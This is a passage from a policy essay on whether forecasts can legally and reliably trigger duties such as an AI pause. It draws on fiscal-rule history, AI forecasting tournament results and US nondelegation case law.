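In December 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act to eliminate the federal deficit by 1991. Each year the president's Office of Management and Budget and the Congressional Budget Office would project the deficit for the coming fiscal year and average their figures if they disagreed. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, would review the result. If the projection exceeded that year's target by more than $10 billion, the president had to order cuts that closed the whole gap, half of them from defence. The law exempted Social Security, interest payments and several programmes for the poor.

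Congress could stop the cuts by passing another law. If either agency forecast a recession, the Act also gave Congress a fast-track vote on suspending the rule, so a forecast could help suspend the required cuts as well as trigger them.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role. Congress then made OMB alone responsible for the final projection, relaxed the targets, and moved the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

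| Fiscal year | Original target, $ billion | Revised target | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The actual deficit exceeded the target in force every year, but the law required cuts only when the projected deficit was too high. In October 1988 OMB projected a deficit of $145.5 billion for fiscal 1989, which was $9.5 billion above the target but just under the $146 billion threshold for cuts. A projection of $146.1 billion would have triggered $10.1 billion of cuts. OMB may have believed its figure, but the president it served had good reason to want one below the threshold. The deficit turned out to be $153 billion.

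The following October, OMB projected a deficit of $116 billion for fiscal 1990. The projection triggered cuts of about $16 billion, most of which Congress soon replaced with other savings. The actual deficit was $221 billion. A weakening economy and the cost of rescuing depositors at failed savings banks explain much of the difference, so optimistic assumptions were not the only cause.

The single test date made other tricks possible. Once a year's October projection was final, extra spending in that year carried no penalty. In 1989 Congress moved a military payday from the first day of fiscal 1990 to the last working day of fiscal 1989, whose projection had long been final. This cut the projected 1990 deficit by about $3 billion without changing what the troops were paid. Congress also removed the Postal Service, which was losing money, from the official budget totals. An AI lab could imitate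 the payday shift by postponing a test that might produce worrying results until just after a quarterly forecast. Frequent forecasts on unannounced dates would make that harder.

By autumn 1990 the projected deficit required cuts of more than $80 billion. Congress instead replaced the system with limits on annual spending and a requirement to offset the cost of new tax cuts or benefits. Legislators could directly control their own spending and tax decisions, whereas the deficit depended heavily on the economy.

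Under the law, the deficit fell from about 5% of GDP in 1986 to under 3% in 1989, and the threat of automatic cuts pushed Congress and the president into negotiations. Strong growth and a temporary rise in tax revenue also helped, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement would have happened without the law. But the trigger became least credible when it required the largest cuts, which is a bad sign for a rule that would pause an industry.

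### Medicare's two triggers

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 included a trigger for savings in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Each spring from 2013, Medicare's chief actuary, a career official, projected the average growth in spending per patient over a five-year period ending two years later. If the projected growth exceeded a target, the Independent Payment Advisory Board, a panel of up to 15 appointed experts, had to propose savings. If the board did not, the Secretary of Health and Human Services had to write the proposal. The savings would take effect automatically unless Congress passed a law to stop them, normally one that saved as much in another way. The board could not ration care, raise premiums or reduce benefits.

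The trigger was never activated. In 2013 the actuary projected growth of 1.15% a year, against a target of 3.03%. Spending per patient really was growing slowly, so this was the correct result, and there is no sign that anyone skewed the projection. But doctors, hospitals and many members of both parties disliked the board, and no president ever appointed anyone to it. In 2017 Medicare's trustees expected growth to exceed the target for the first time in 2021. Congress abolished the board in February 2018.

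A legal duty that has not yet been triggered is easy to repeal. It has few defenders because it hasn't yet saved any money or prevented any harm, while the people it would restrain already know who they are and can lobby against it. Writing an AI pause into law years ahead would give developers the same opportunity before the pause ever applied.

The other trigger is the Medicare funding warning, created by a 2003 law. The programme's trustees project how much of its spending will come from general taxation instead of payroll taxes, premiums and other dedicated income. If they project in two annual reports in a row that this share will pass 45% within seven years, the president has to propose legislation and Congress has to consider it under faster procedures.

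The trustees issued the first warning in 2007. President Bush sent Congress a bill in February 2008, and that July the House of Representatives voted to switch off the faster procedure. More warnings followed every year until 2013, and they resumed in 2018. Congress has not passed a law in response to any of them. The forecasts triggered the warnings as intended, but the warnings only created a duty to make and discuss proposals. So if a forecast only obliges an AI regulator to inspect the labs and publish a decision, the law needs a default that takes effect when the regulator does nothing.

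### Optimistic forecasts under Europe's deficit limit

EU members are supposed to keep their planned and actual budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Each government forecasts its own deficit for the next few years. If a country breaks the limit, the EU's finance ministers can require it to correct the deficit and can eventually fine it if it uses the euro, but they don't have to. No country has yet paid a fine for its deficit.

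The economist Jeffrey Frankel found in 2011 that official budget forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, and more so at longer horizons:

| Horizon | Average optimism, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| One year | 0.2 |
| Two years | 0.8 |
| Three years | 1.5 |

A bias of 1.5 points turns an honest forecast of a 4% deficit into one of 2.5%, which is below the 3% limit. In *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (2013), Frankel and Jesse Schreger showed that the limit itself made the bias worse. Eurozone governments were especially over-optimistic when their deficits were already above 3% at the time of the forecast, and they predicted rapid improvements that did not come. This is stronger evidence of motive than a general tendency towards optimism would be, because the bias grew when an honest forecast would have shown a deficit above the limit.

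Measured figures can also be unreliable. Greece planned for a deficit of 3.7% of GDP in 2009, and after several revisions the official figure was above 15%. Its statistics for earlier years had also been badly wrong. A rule therefore needs an independent source for the figure that triggers it, whether that figure is a measurement or a forecast.

### Do independent forecasters help?

Frankel and Schreger found less bias in eurozone countries where an independent institution provided budget forecasts. Since 2013 EU law has required eurozone governments to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. A later study by Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues (2019) also linked fiscal councils to more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. Neither study proves that independent bodies improved the forecasts, since a government that already intends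 to forecast honestly has less reason to avoid creating one.

Making forecasters independent also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Britain set up the Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010 to take forecasting away from the finance ministry. For years the office wrongly predicted that productivity growth would return to its old rate, until it cut its forecast sharply in 2017.

Chile has gone further and uses expert panels much as a forecast trigger would. Its budget rule ties government spending to the revenue the country would collect if the economy and the price of copper, its main export, were at their normal levels. Independent experts estimate those levels, and the finance ministry averages their estimates after dropping the extremes. Frankel credits this arrangement with helping Chile avoid the optimism he found elsewhere. But the panels control only the estimates. The government sets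 the target, and it lowered the required surplus from 1% of GDP to 0.5% and then to zero between 2007 and 2009. A government could similarly weaken an AI law that protected the forecasters but let a minister change the threshold.

### Why the river rule held up better

Lake Mead's level is a physical quantity that anyone can check against a gauge, and it can't be changed on paper the way Congress could lower a projected deficit by moving a payday. Even the 2022 adjustment concerned a known volume of water. The water cuts also came in steps. Crossing the first threshold reduced the states' supply by 333,000 acre-feet, about 4% of the normal amount, and each later threshold added only about 84,000 acre-feet to the cut, or roughly 1%. Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, the cuts had to close the whole gap at once, which by 1990 meant more than $80 billion.

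The short horizon probably mattered most for accuracy. Using the same published method, the same agency was within about four feet at four and a half months but off by 47 feet at sixteen. Publication let outsiders such as Wang and colleagues trace the bias to its cause, though it did not prevent errors. The Bureau of Reclamation also published criticism by its own staff in its *Peer Review Summary* (2026), where two employees questioned a proposed change to the forecasts and the team replied that wider, more reliable ranges should take priority in the second year. OMB, by contrast, combined a forecast of the whole economy with policy assumptions, and it answered to a president with a stake in the result.

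The states had also accepted the rule before the first shortage, when nobody knew what year it would come. They all depended on the same reservoir, so a state that defeated the trigger would have put its own supply at risk. The rule needed the states' agreement to continue as well as to start. Once they could no longer agree, the government replaced Lake Mead's automatic bands with a fixed cut and its own discretion.

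A forecast of how much computing power AI companies will have installed by the end of next quarter would share most of these advantages, because it concerns something physical, looks only a few months ahead, and could be checked by inspectors counting chips. An estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is much more like a deficit projection, because it depends on many disputed assumptions and crossing a single threshold could cost a company billions.

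## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Forecasters now have a fair record on what AI systems will be able to do, such as the score that the best model will reach on a test by a certain date, but almost no record on how much harm AI will cause. Their largest mistakes about capabilities have mostly been to expect progress too late. If a rule is triggered by forecasts, mistakes of this kind can keep it from taking effect when it should.

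### The 2022 tournament

The tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about extinction also included short-term questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025.

Some of those questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI models. MATH contains competition mathematics, MMLU general knowledge and QuALITY questions about long passages of text. Another question was when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had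 assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster progress in AI raises all the scores in the table together, so the four results are better evidence of one large mistake about the pace of progress than of four separate mistakes. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

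Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across the whole set of questions. Both groups were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A regulator who adjusted forecasts on the assumption that forecasters always underestimate new technology would have made the hydrogen forecasts less accurate.

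A group's median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which is a large gain, but the medians did not beat a simple formula that extended the recent trend. The questions somewhat favored the formula, because many of the 38 concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and nothing suggests that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad result. Still, before paying for a panel, a regulator should at least check whether it can beat a trend line.

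### A standing panel of experts

The institute has since set up something much closer to what a forecast trigger would need. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel, called LEAP, started in June 2025, so only a few of its forecasts can be checked so far:

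| Question | Median expert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists days to solve. The best score was 19% when the expert panel made its forecasts in summer 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reports that the best score had reached 41% by the end of the year. The median expert had given about a 25% chance to a score above that, so the panel moderately underestimated progress.

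The programming forecast looks much worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert did not expect AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score within weeks of the survey closing in December 2025. However, a reader pointed out under the post that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three of those five between them. The forecast was therefore proved wrong by only a couple of additional problems.

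METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase from 1.5 hours was already 84% of what the median expert expected by the end of the year. Labs have released stronger models since, so both forecasts will probably prove too low.

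The same survey repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One upward revision doesn't show that a panel adjusts too slowly, but a regulator would have reason to suspect it if every later survey also moved up, as with the European Central Bank's five upward revisions in a row.

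### A proof that may not count

LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, six of which were unsolved at the time. The survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, and 277 experts took part (LEAP, 2025). The median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

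On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, endorsed it the next day. So an event the experts had given a 10% chance happened more than a year before the deadline. This alone is only weak evidence against their accuracy, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

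The question's official resolution is also uncertain. Under the rules in Murphy and colleagues' paper, a "Yes" requires credible reports from the Clay institute that somebody has found a solution. If people found it with AI help, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without the AI. If the Clay institute reports nothing by the deadline, the answer is "No".

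*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge acknowledging the AI's help with the words "working with Claude". The condition involving the Clay institute is harder to meet. *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the institute will not award the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. Its rules also require at least two years between publication and payment. LEAP's question doesn't depend on the payment, so a statement that the proof is a solution might be enough. But if the institute waits, the official answer for the end of 2027 will be "No", even though AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis a year earlier.

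Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities mentioned the two-year rule, so the 10% partly reflects how long the Clay institute takes to confirm a solution. A panelist who thought there was a 25% chance that AI would help solve a problem by the end of 2027, but only a 40% chance that the institute would then confirm it in time, would answer 10%.

A regulator worried about capable AI needs the 25%. To get it, the regulator would have to ask a question that a proof checker or a test can settle within days.

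Wording also matters for LEAP's question about FrontierMath, which covers only Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark as they stood in April 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems. That score doesn't resolve LEAP's question, but it makes the experts' median forecasts of 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030 look far too low.

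### When the organisers misread their own question

In LEAP's first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one fitted best. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the original report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers on an online forum noticed the error. One of them, titotal, wrote *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which sets out why the expected share of panelists choosing a scenario differs from the probability of that scenario.

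Suppose a panelist believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it comes, 90% of the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, 20% will say so anyway. The share of the panel that this person should expect to choose "rapid" is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

A 30% trigger would fire on the second number but not the first. It's also unclear which question the panelists answered, since the scenarios ran to more than three pages and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

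The institute corrected its wording and argued that the mistake affected none of the report's main findings. It also had a decent reason for asking the odd question, because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress has been, whereas anyone can count votes. The institute's defence is fair for a report with 18 questions, but it would not work for a law whose start date depended on a single question.

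### Experts on biological risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters about epidemics that people might cause with AI's help. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The experts expected a model to reach that level in about 2030, but a model had already done so in early 2025.

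If a law had imposed a duty when this panel put the risk at 1% or more, the duty would not have applied, because the panel's estimate was 0.3%. But by the experts' own reasoning, the risk was already 1.5%. They had misjudged a fact about the present that anyone with access to the model could have checked by running the test.

This seems to be the most avoidable kind of missed alarm. A regulator could give panelists the latest test results before they answer. Or it could ask them in advance for the risk under each possible test result, then use the answer that matches the actual result. The second method relies on opinion only for what can't be measured, though it doesn't make the 1.5% itself more reliable.

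### Questions on which forecasters expected too much

The best contrary evidence comes from a survey of forecasts for 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, mostly recruited through social media and the site's newsletter. Many were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so this group was especially likely to expect too much.

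| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
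| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters expected too much progress in fixing software and far too much public concern, but on most of the other measures their forecasts were about right or too low. The revenue forecast was too low partly because the organisers had supplied an out-of-date starting figure. But someone who started from the right figure, $6.4 billion, and assumed that revenue would triple would still have forecast only $19 billion.

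On FrontierMath these forecasters came closer than LEAP's experts, although they answered about six months earlier. This is only one question, and AI progressed quickly in 2025, which favored people who already expected it to. In a slow year the same group might have done much worse. Still, the result suggests that a legislature shouldn't assume the most eminent panel will be the most accurate.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is a stronger test because it described one of the fastest paths to superhuman AI of any detailed scenario published by then. Its authors graded it in 2026 and judged that progress had been running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* wrongly predicted a sharp rise in public concern about AI and a Chinese government campaign to merge the country's AI projects. The estimate of pace deserves some caution because the authors chose the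 measures and did the grading themselves. If that figure is about right, *AI 2027* was closer on the pace of progress than the superforecasters of 2022.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also took part in the 2025 survey. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Each overestimated progress on the benchmark they predicted worst, either SWE-Bench Verified or RE-Bench.

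Forecasting sites and markets add little evidence about how accurate AI forecasts have been. Metaculus's tournament in early 2026 mixed AI questions with ones about elections and petrol prices, so the overall scores don't show how accurate anyone was on AI alone. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model resolve often, but they cover only a week ahead.

### Replaying a trigger

Some of these forecasts are precise enough to show what a trigger based on them would have done. Two come from the AI Digest survey, in which respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own models' risk ratings during 2025. OpenAI rated each area of risk as low, medium, high or critical. A "high" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks meant, among other things, that a model could help someone with basic training create such a threat.

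| Event that happened | Forecast | Trigger at 10% | Trigger at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters, 2022) | Silent | Silent |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% (experts, 2022) | Silent | Silent |
| OpenAI's biological and related rating rises to "high" in 2025 | 30% (start of 2025) | Fires | Silent |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rises to "medium" in 2025 | 60% (start of 2025) | Fires | Fires |
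| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | 10% (September 2025) | Depends on the wording | Silent |

In the last row, a law worded "at least 10%" triggers 14 months before the Riemann proof, but one worded "more than 10%" does not trigger. Medians often land on round numbers because people answer in round numbers, so drafters would do better to choose a threshold such as 9% or 11%.

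The biological rating matters most for regulation. A rule requiring audits once the forecast probability reached 10% would have taken effect at the start of the year, before OpenAI raised the rating, but a rule requiring a pause at 50% would not have taken effect before the change. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters considered whether a model could devise a truly new kind of threat, which still seems beyond current models, and underestimated how much a model could help a novice with a known one.

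The Olympiad rows are a somewhat unfair test of forecast-based triggers, because those forecasts were three years old by the time of the event. A real trigger would use fresh forecasts, which would surely have risen as models improved. The Olympiad rows show what could happen if a legislature commissioned one large study and then relied on it for years.

The table contains only events that happened, so it can't show false alarms, but the same survey provides an example. Its median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was 88%, which means the typical forecaster saw about a 50% chance that the score would reach that level. A trigger tied to a score of 88% would have fired if its threshold were a 10% probability, and perhaps if it were 50%, but the score reached only 80.9%.

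The forecasters also gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, the risk that models could manipulate people's beliefs. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so there is no way to tell whether an alarm based on this forecast would have been false. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh would reject such a question from the start because one company controlled the measure.

At a 10% threshold, the trigger would in fact have fired on all four of the survey's questions about OpenAI's ratings, including one on autonomy, to which the forecasters gave 65%. A trigger that fires every time gives a regulator no help in deciding which danger to deal with. For the three ratings with an outcome, all of which rose, the Brier score was:

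((0.60 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²) / 3 = 0.26

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Three related questions are far too few to conclude that the forecasters are bad at this, but they are the closest available test of the forecasts an AI law would use. Even these ratings are a company's own assessment of what its models can do, and they don't measure any harm that followed.

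### AI systems as forecasters

Abaluck's evaluator models would have to forecast at least as well as people before a regulator could rely on them. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with people on ForecastBench, which uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI system had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute extended the trend and estimated that AI systems would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

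Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that it might not mean much if AI systems catch up with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in 2024, while new AI systems keep joining and answer different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, which adds uncertainty. With enough attempts, some system will eventually pass the human score by luck. Many questions also concern share prices, weather or sport, where quick access to data matters more than judgment.

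Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to play down their rivals. But most of these criticisms come from forecasters on the LEAP panel, and they are sound even though Good Judgment repeats them. In early 2026, the best AI system's error was almost 50% higher than the superforecasters' on the questions taken from prediction markets, which depend more on judgment.

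Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. Its professionals are forecasters whom it picks for their record on the site. From January to April 2026, ten of them answered 99 questions, as did a team of the ten best bots, which Metaculus chose by their results on other questions. For a question that resolves "Yes", the bots' score is:

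100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals tied, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in early 2026. If the professionals had given the eventual outcome a 50% chance, those averages would correspond to the bots giving it about 41% in 2025 and 49.4% in 2026. The 2026 gap is too small to distinguish from luck, since the 95% range for that average runs from −4.9 to 2.4.

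The bot team performed on par with the professional team, but nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A regulator would therefore need several evaluators, as Abaluck proposes, though adding more doesn't always improve accuracy. Metaculus found that the bot team's accuracy stopped improving at about ten bots and then declined, presumably because the weaker bots lowered it.

Results from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to everyone, support the same conclusion. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, checked the summer contest partway through and found that only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again. With that much luck involved, finishing first rather than third is weak evidence of greater skill.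 At that point Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win in the summer and a 95% chance that one would win a Cup before 2030.

The blog also reports stories of large profits, including one about a founder whose AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such profits are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. A person may need hours of research to find a mispriced contract, while a bot can look through hundreds of contracts a week, so a bot no more accurate than a good human forecaster can still make far more money.

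An AI forecast described in the blog cost $8 and took five minutes. For a trigger, this speed may be more useful than greater accuracy. A regulator could request a new forecast every day, which would avoid the problem with the Olympiad forecasts, which were out of date. It could also request a forecast of what would happen without the duty, which a market can't easily price.

Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because such events depend so much on chance. The results so far fit their prediction, since AI has only matched trained people. The next year or two should show whether it does better.

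### From short questions to catastrophes

The questions in these contests resolve within months, and most concern familiar kinds of events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tested whether people who were more accurate on near-term questions held a particular view of long-term danger. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the 2022 participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so selecting the most accurate forecasters would not have helped a regulator decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

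Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions. The participants differed little in short-term accuracy, and all their short-term questions came from a single three-year period, so a weak link could easily have gone unnoticed. The institute can look again when more questions resolve in 2030. But Abaluck's plan to test evaluators on release dates and benchmark scores depends on a link that nobody has yet found among people.

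AI forecasters have not shown a track record on questions about AI's future. Astral Codex Ten asked two of them for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with technical checks on data centres. One answered 1% and the other 2.2%. Although these figures are close, a rule triggered at 2% would take effect under the second forecast but not the first. Astral Codex Ten, which supports such a treaty, did not accept the answers because it judged the question too unlike those on which AI forecasters had proved themselves. That may well be right, but a lab facing a pause could make the same objection to a forecast of catastrophe.

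In a small pilot survey in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become at least three times as fast before 2029. The median specialist said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI systems could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. The two groups largely agreed about what that capability would mean for the pace of progress, which suggests that they disagreed mainly about how likely AI systems were to reach it.

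The specialists and superforecasters disagreed about harm. They were asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving of the world's energy use in a single year. The specialists' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. The sample was too small for the exact figures to mean much, but its size is unlikely to explain a difference of more than thirty times. The specialists' forecasts would meet a 10% threshold for a pause and the superforecasters' would not, and no question resolved so far can show which group is right.

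## Whether the law allows a forecast to switch on a duty

A forecast from a prediction market or an expert panel has no legal force of its own. A legislature would have to give it that force, and courts would then look at who produced the forecast, who could overrule it and how an affected company could challenge it. They would care much less about whether it was accurate. In the United States, Congress can almost certainly make a duty depend on a forecast, but it is much less clear that people outside government can issue the forecast that triggers the duty.

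### Making a duty depend on a finding

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress can't give that power away. But it can write a rule and let someone else decide whether the rule's conditions are met. *Field v. Clark* (1892) concerned a law that let in sugar, coffee and a few other goods duty-free. If the president found that a country exporting these goods charged unreasonable duties on American products, tariffs already written into the law would apply to those goods from that country. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had made the rule and the president only decided whether its condition was met.

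*J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) allowed more discretion. Congress had told the president to adjust tariffs, by up to half, to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. An importer objected when the tariff on barium dioxide rose from four to six cents a pound. The Court ruled that Congress may delegate such decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and this is still the test. Only two delegations have failed it, both in 1935. One let the president ban certain oil shipments without indicating when to do so, and the other let him approve codes of conduct for entire industries.

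A law that specified the forecast question, a 10% threshold and the resulting duty would leave officials less choice than most laws that have passed this test. It might also satisfy judges who want a stricter test. Justice Gorsuch, one of them, accepted in a 2019 dissent that Congress may make a rule's application depend on facts the executive finds. Those judges would still have to decide whether a 10% chance of catastrophe counts as a fact.

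Two cases suggest that a forecast can serve. When members of Congress challenged the 1985 budget law, the trial court rejected their nondelegation argument, reasoning that officials had only to find and predict facts. The Supreme Court later decided that case on other grounds. The more recent one is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), about a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter, telecommunications companies must pay a share of their revenue into it:

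Share = the fund's projected expenses / the companies' projected revenue

In early 2022 the share was 25.2%, so a company that expected $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million. Six of the nine justices upheld the scheme, which bases a binding charge directly on two forecasts.

Those forecasts look only a few months ahead and concern ordinary spending and sales. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*, a law firm's summary, says that the acceptable amount of discretion still depends on how much power Congress confers. Pausing an industry is a much greater power than charging phone companies. A law authorizing a pause would therefore be legally safer if it also set a maximum length for the pause and the conditions for ending it.

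### Letting a market or a private panel make the finding

The Court is stricter about private decision-makers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set hours and wages for the whole industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the rule-makers' interests could conflict with those of the people bound by the rules. In 1940, the Court upheld a replacement law that let boards of coal companies only propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change.

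The telecommunications fund raised the same problem, because a private non-profit company prepares the fund's projections. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews them and sets the final figure, but the challengers complained that the FCC nearly always agreed with the company. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the majority answered that a private recommendation is lawful if it can't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

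Under this reasoning, an official could accept a private expert panel's forecast every time, provided the official really had the power to refuse it. The reasoning gives less support to a trigger that nobody has to approve. The challengers pointed out that the FCC's figure is "deemed approved" after 14 days, but the majority replied that the FCC had already reviewed the projections and set the figure before those 14 days began. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether silence alone would count as approval.

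No court has ruled on a law that imposes a safety duty when a market price crosses a set threshold. Defenders of such a law could cite two precedents. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a tobacco inspection law that applied to a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed. The Court reasoned that Congress had written the rule and the vote was only a condition for applying it. Federal law also uses a market price to determine what one private party owes another. Someone who loses a lawsuit in federal court pays interest on the judgment at a rate taken from the market yield on one-year Treasury securities.

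But nobody buys Treasury securities to change what a losing defendant owes. A market on AI harm would be small enough to manipulate, and a developer's rivals could trade in it, which is close to what the Court objected to in the coal law. A judge who had read the evidence on manipulation would have good reason to follow the coal precedent rather than the Treasury one.

Making the panel part of the government wouldn't fully solve this. A 2008 law let Amtrak, the national passenger railway, write performance standards jointly with a federal agency, and those standards affected the freight railways that share its tracks. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2013 because it considered Amtrak private, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose. The appeals court struck the law down again in 2016, partly because it found it unfair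 to give a self-interested body regulatory power over its competitors. In 2018 it removed a clause that could have forced the agency into binding arbitration, and let the rest stand because the agency could now refuse Amtrak's proposals. An AI panel that included lab employees would be open to the same legal challenge unless a disinterested official could refuse its forecast.

The power to refuse may not be enough. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a law on horse racing because a federal agency could not rewrite the rules that a private authority proposed. Congress then gave the agency the power to change them, and the court accepted that part of the law. An AI regulator with a similar power could change a forecast of 12% to 8%, which a forecast trigger is meant to prevent. However, in *Consumers' Research*, Justice Jackson doubted whether the limit on private delegation should exist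 as a separate doctrine.

### Who may issue the binding number

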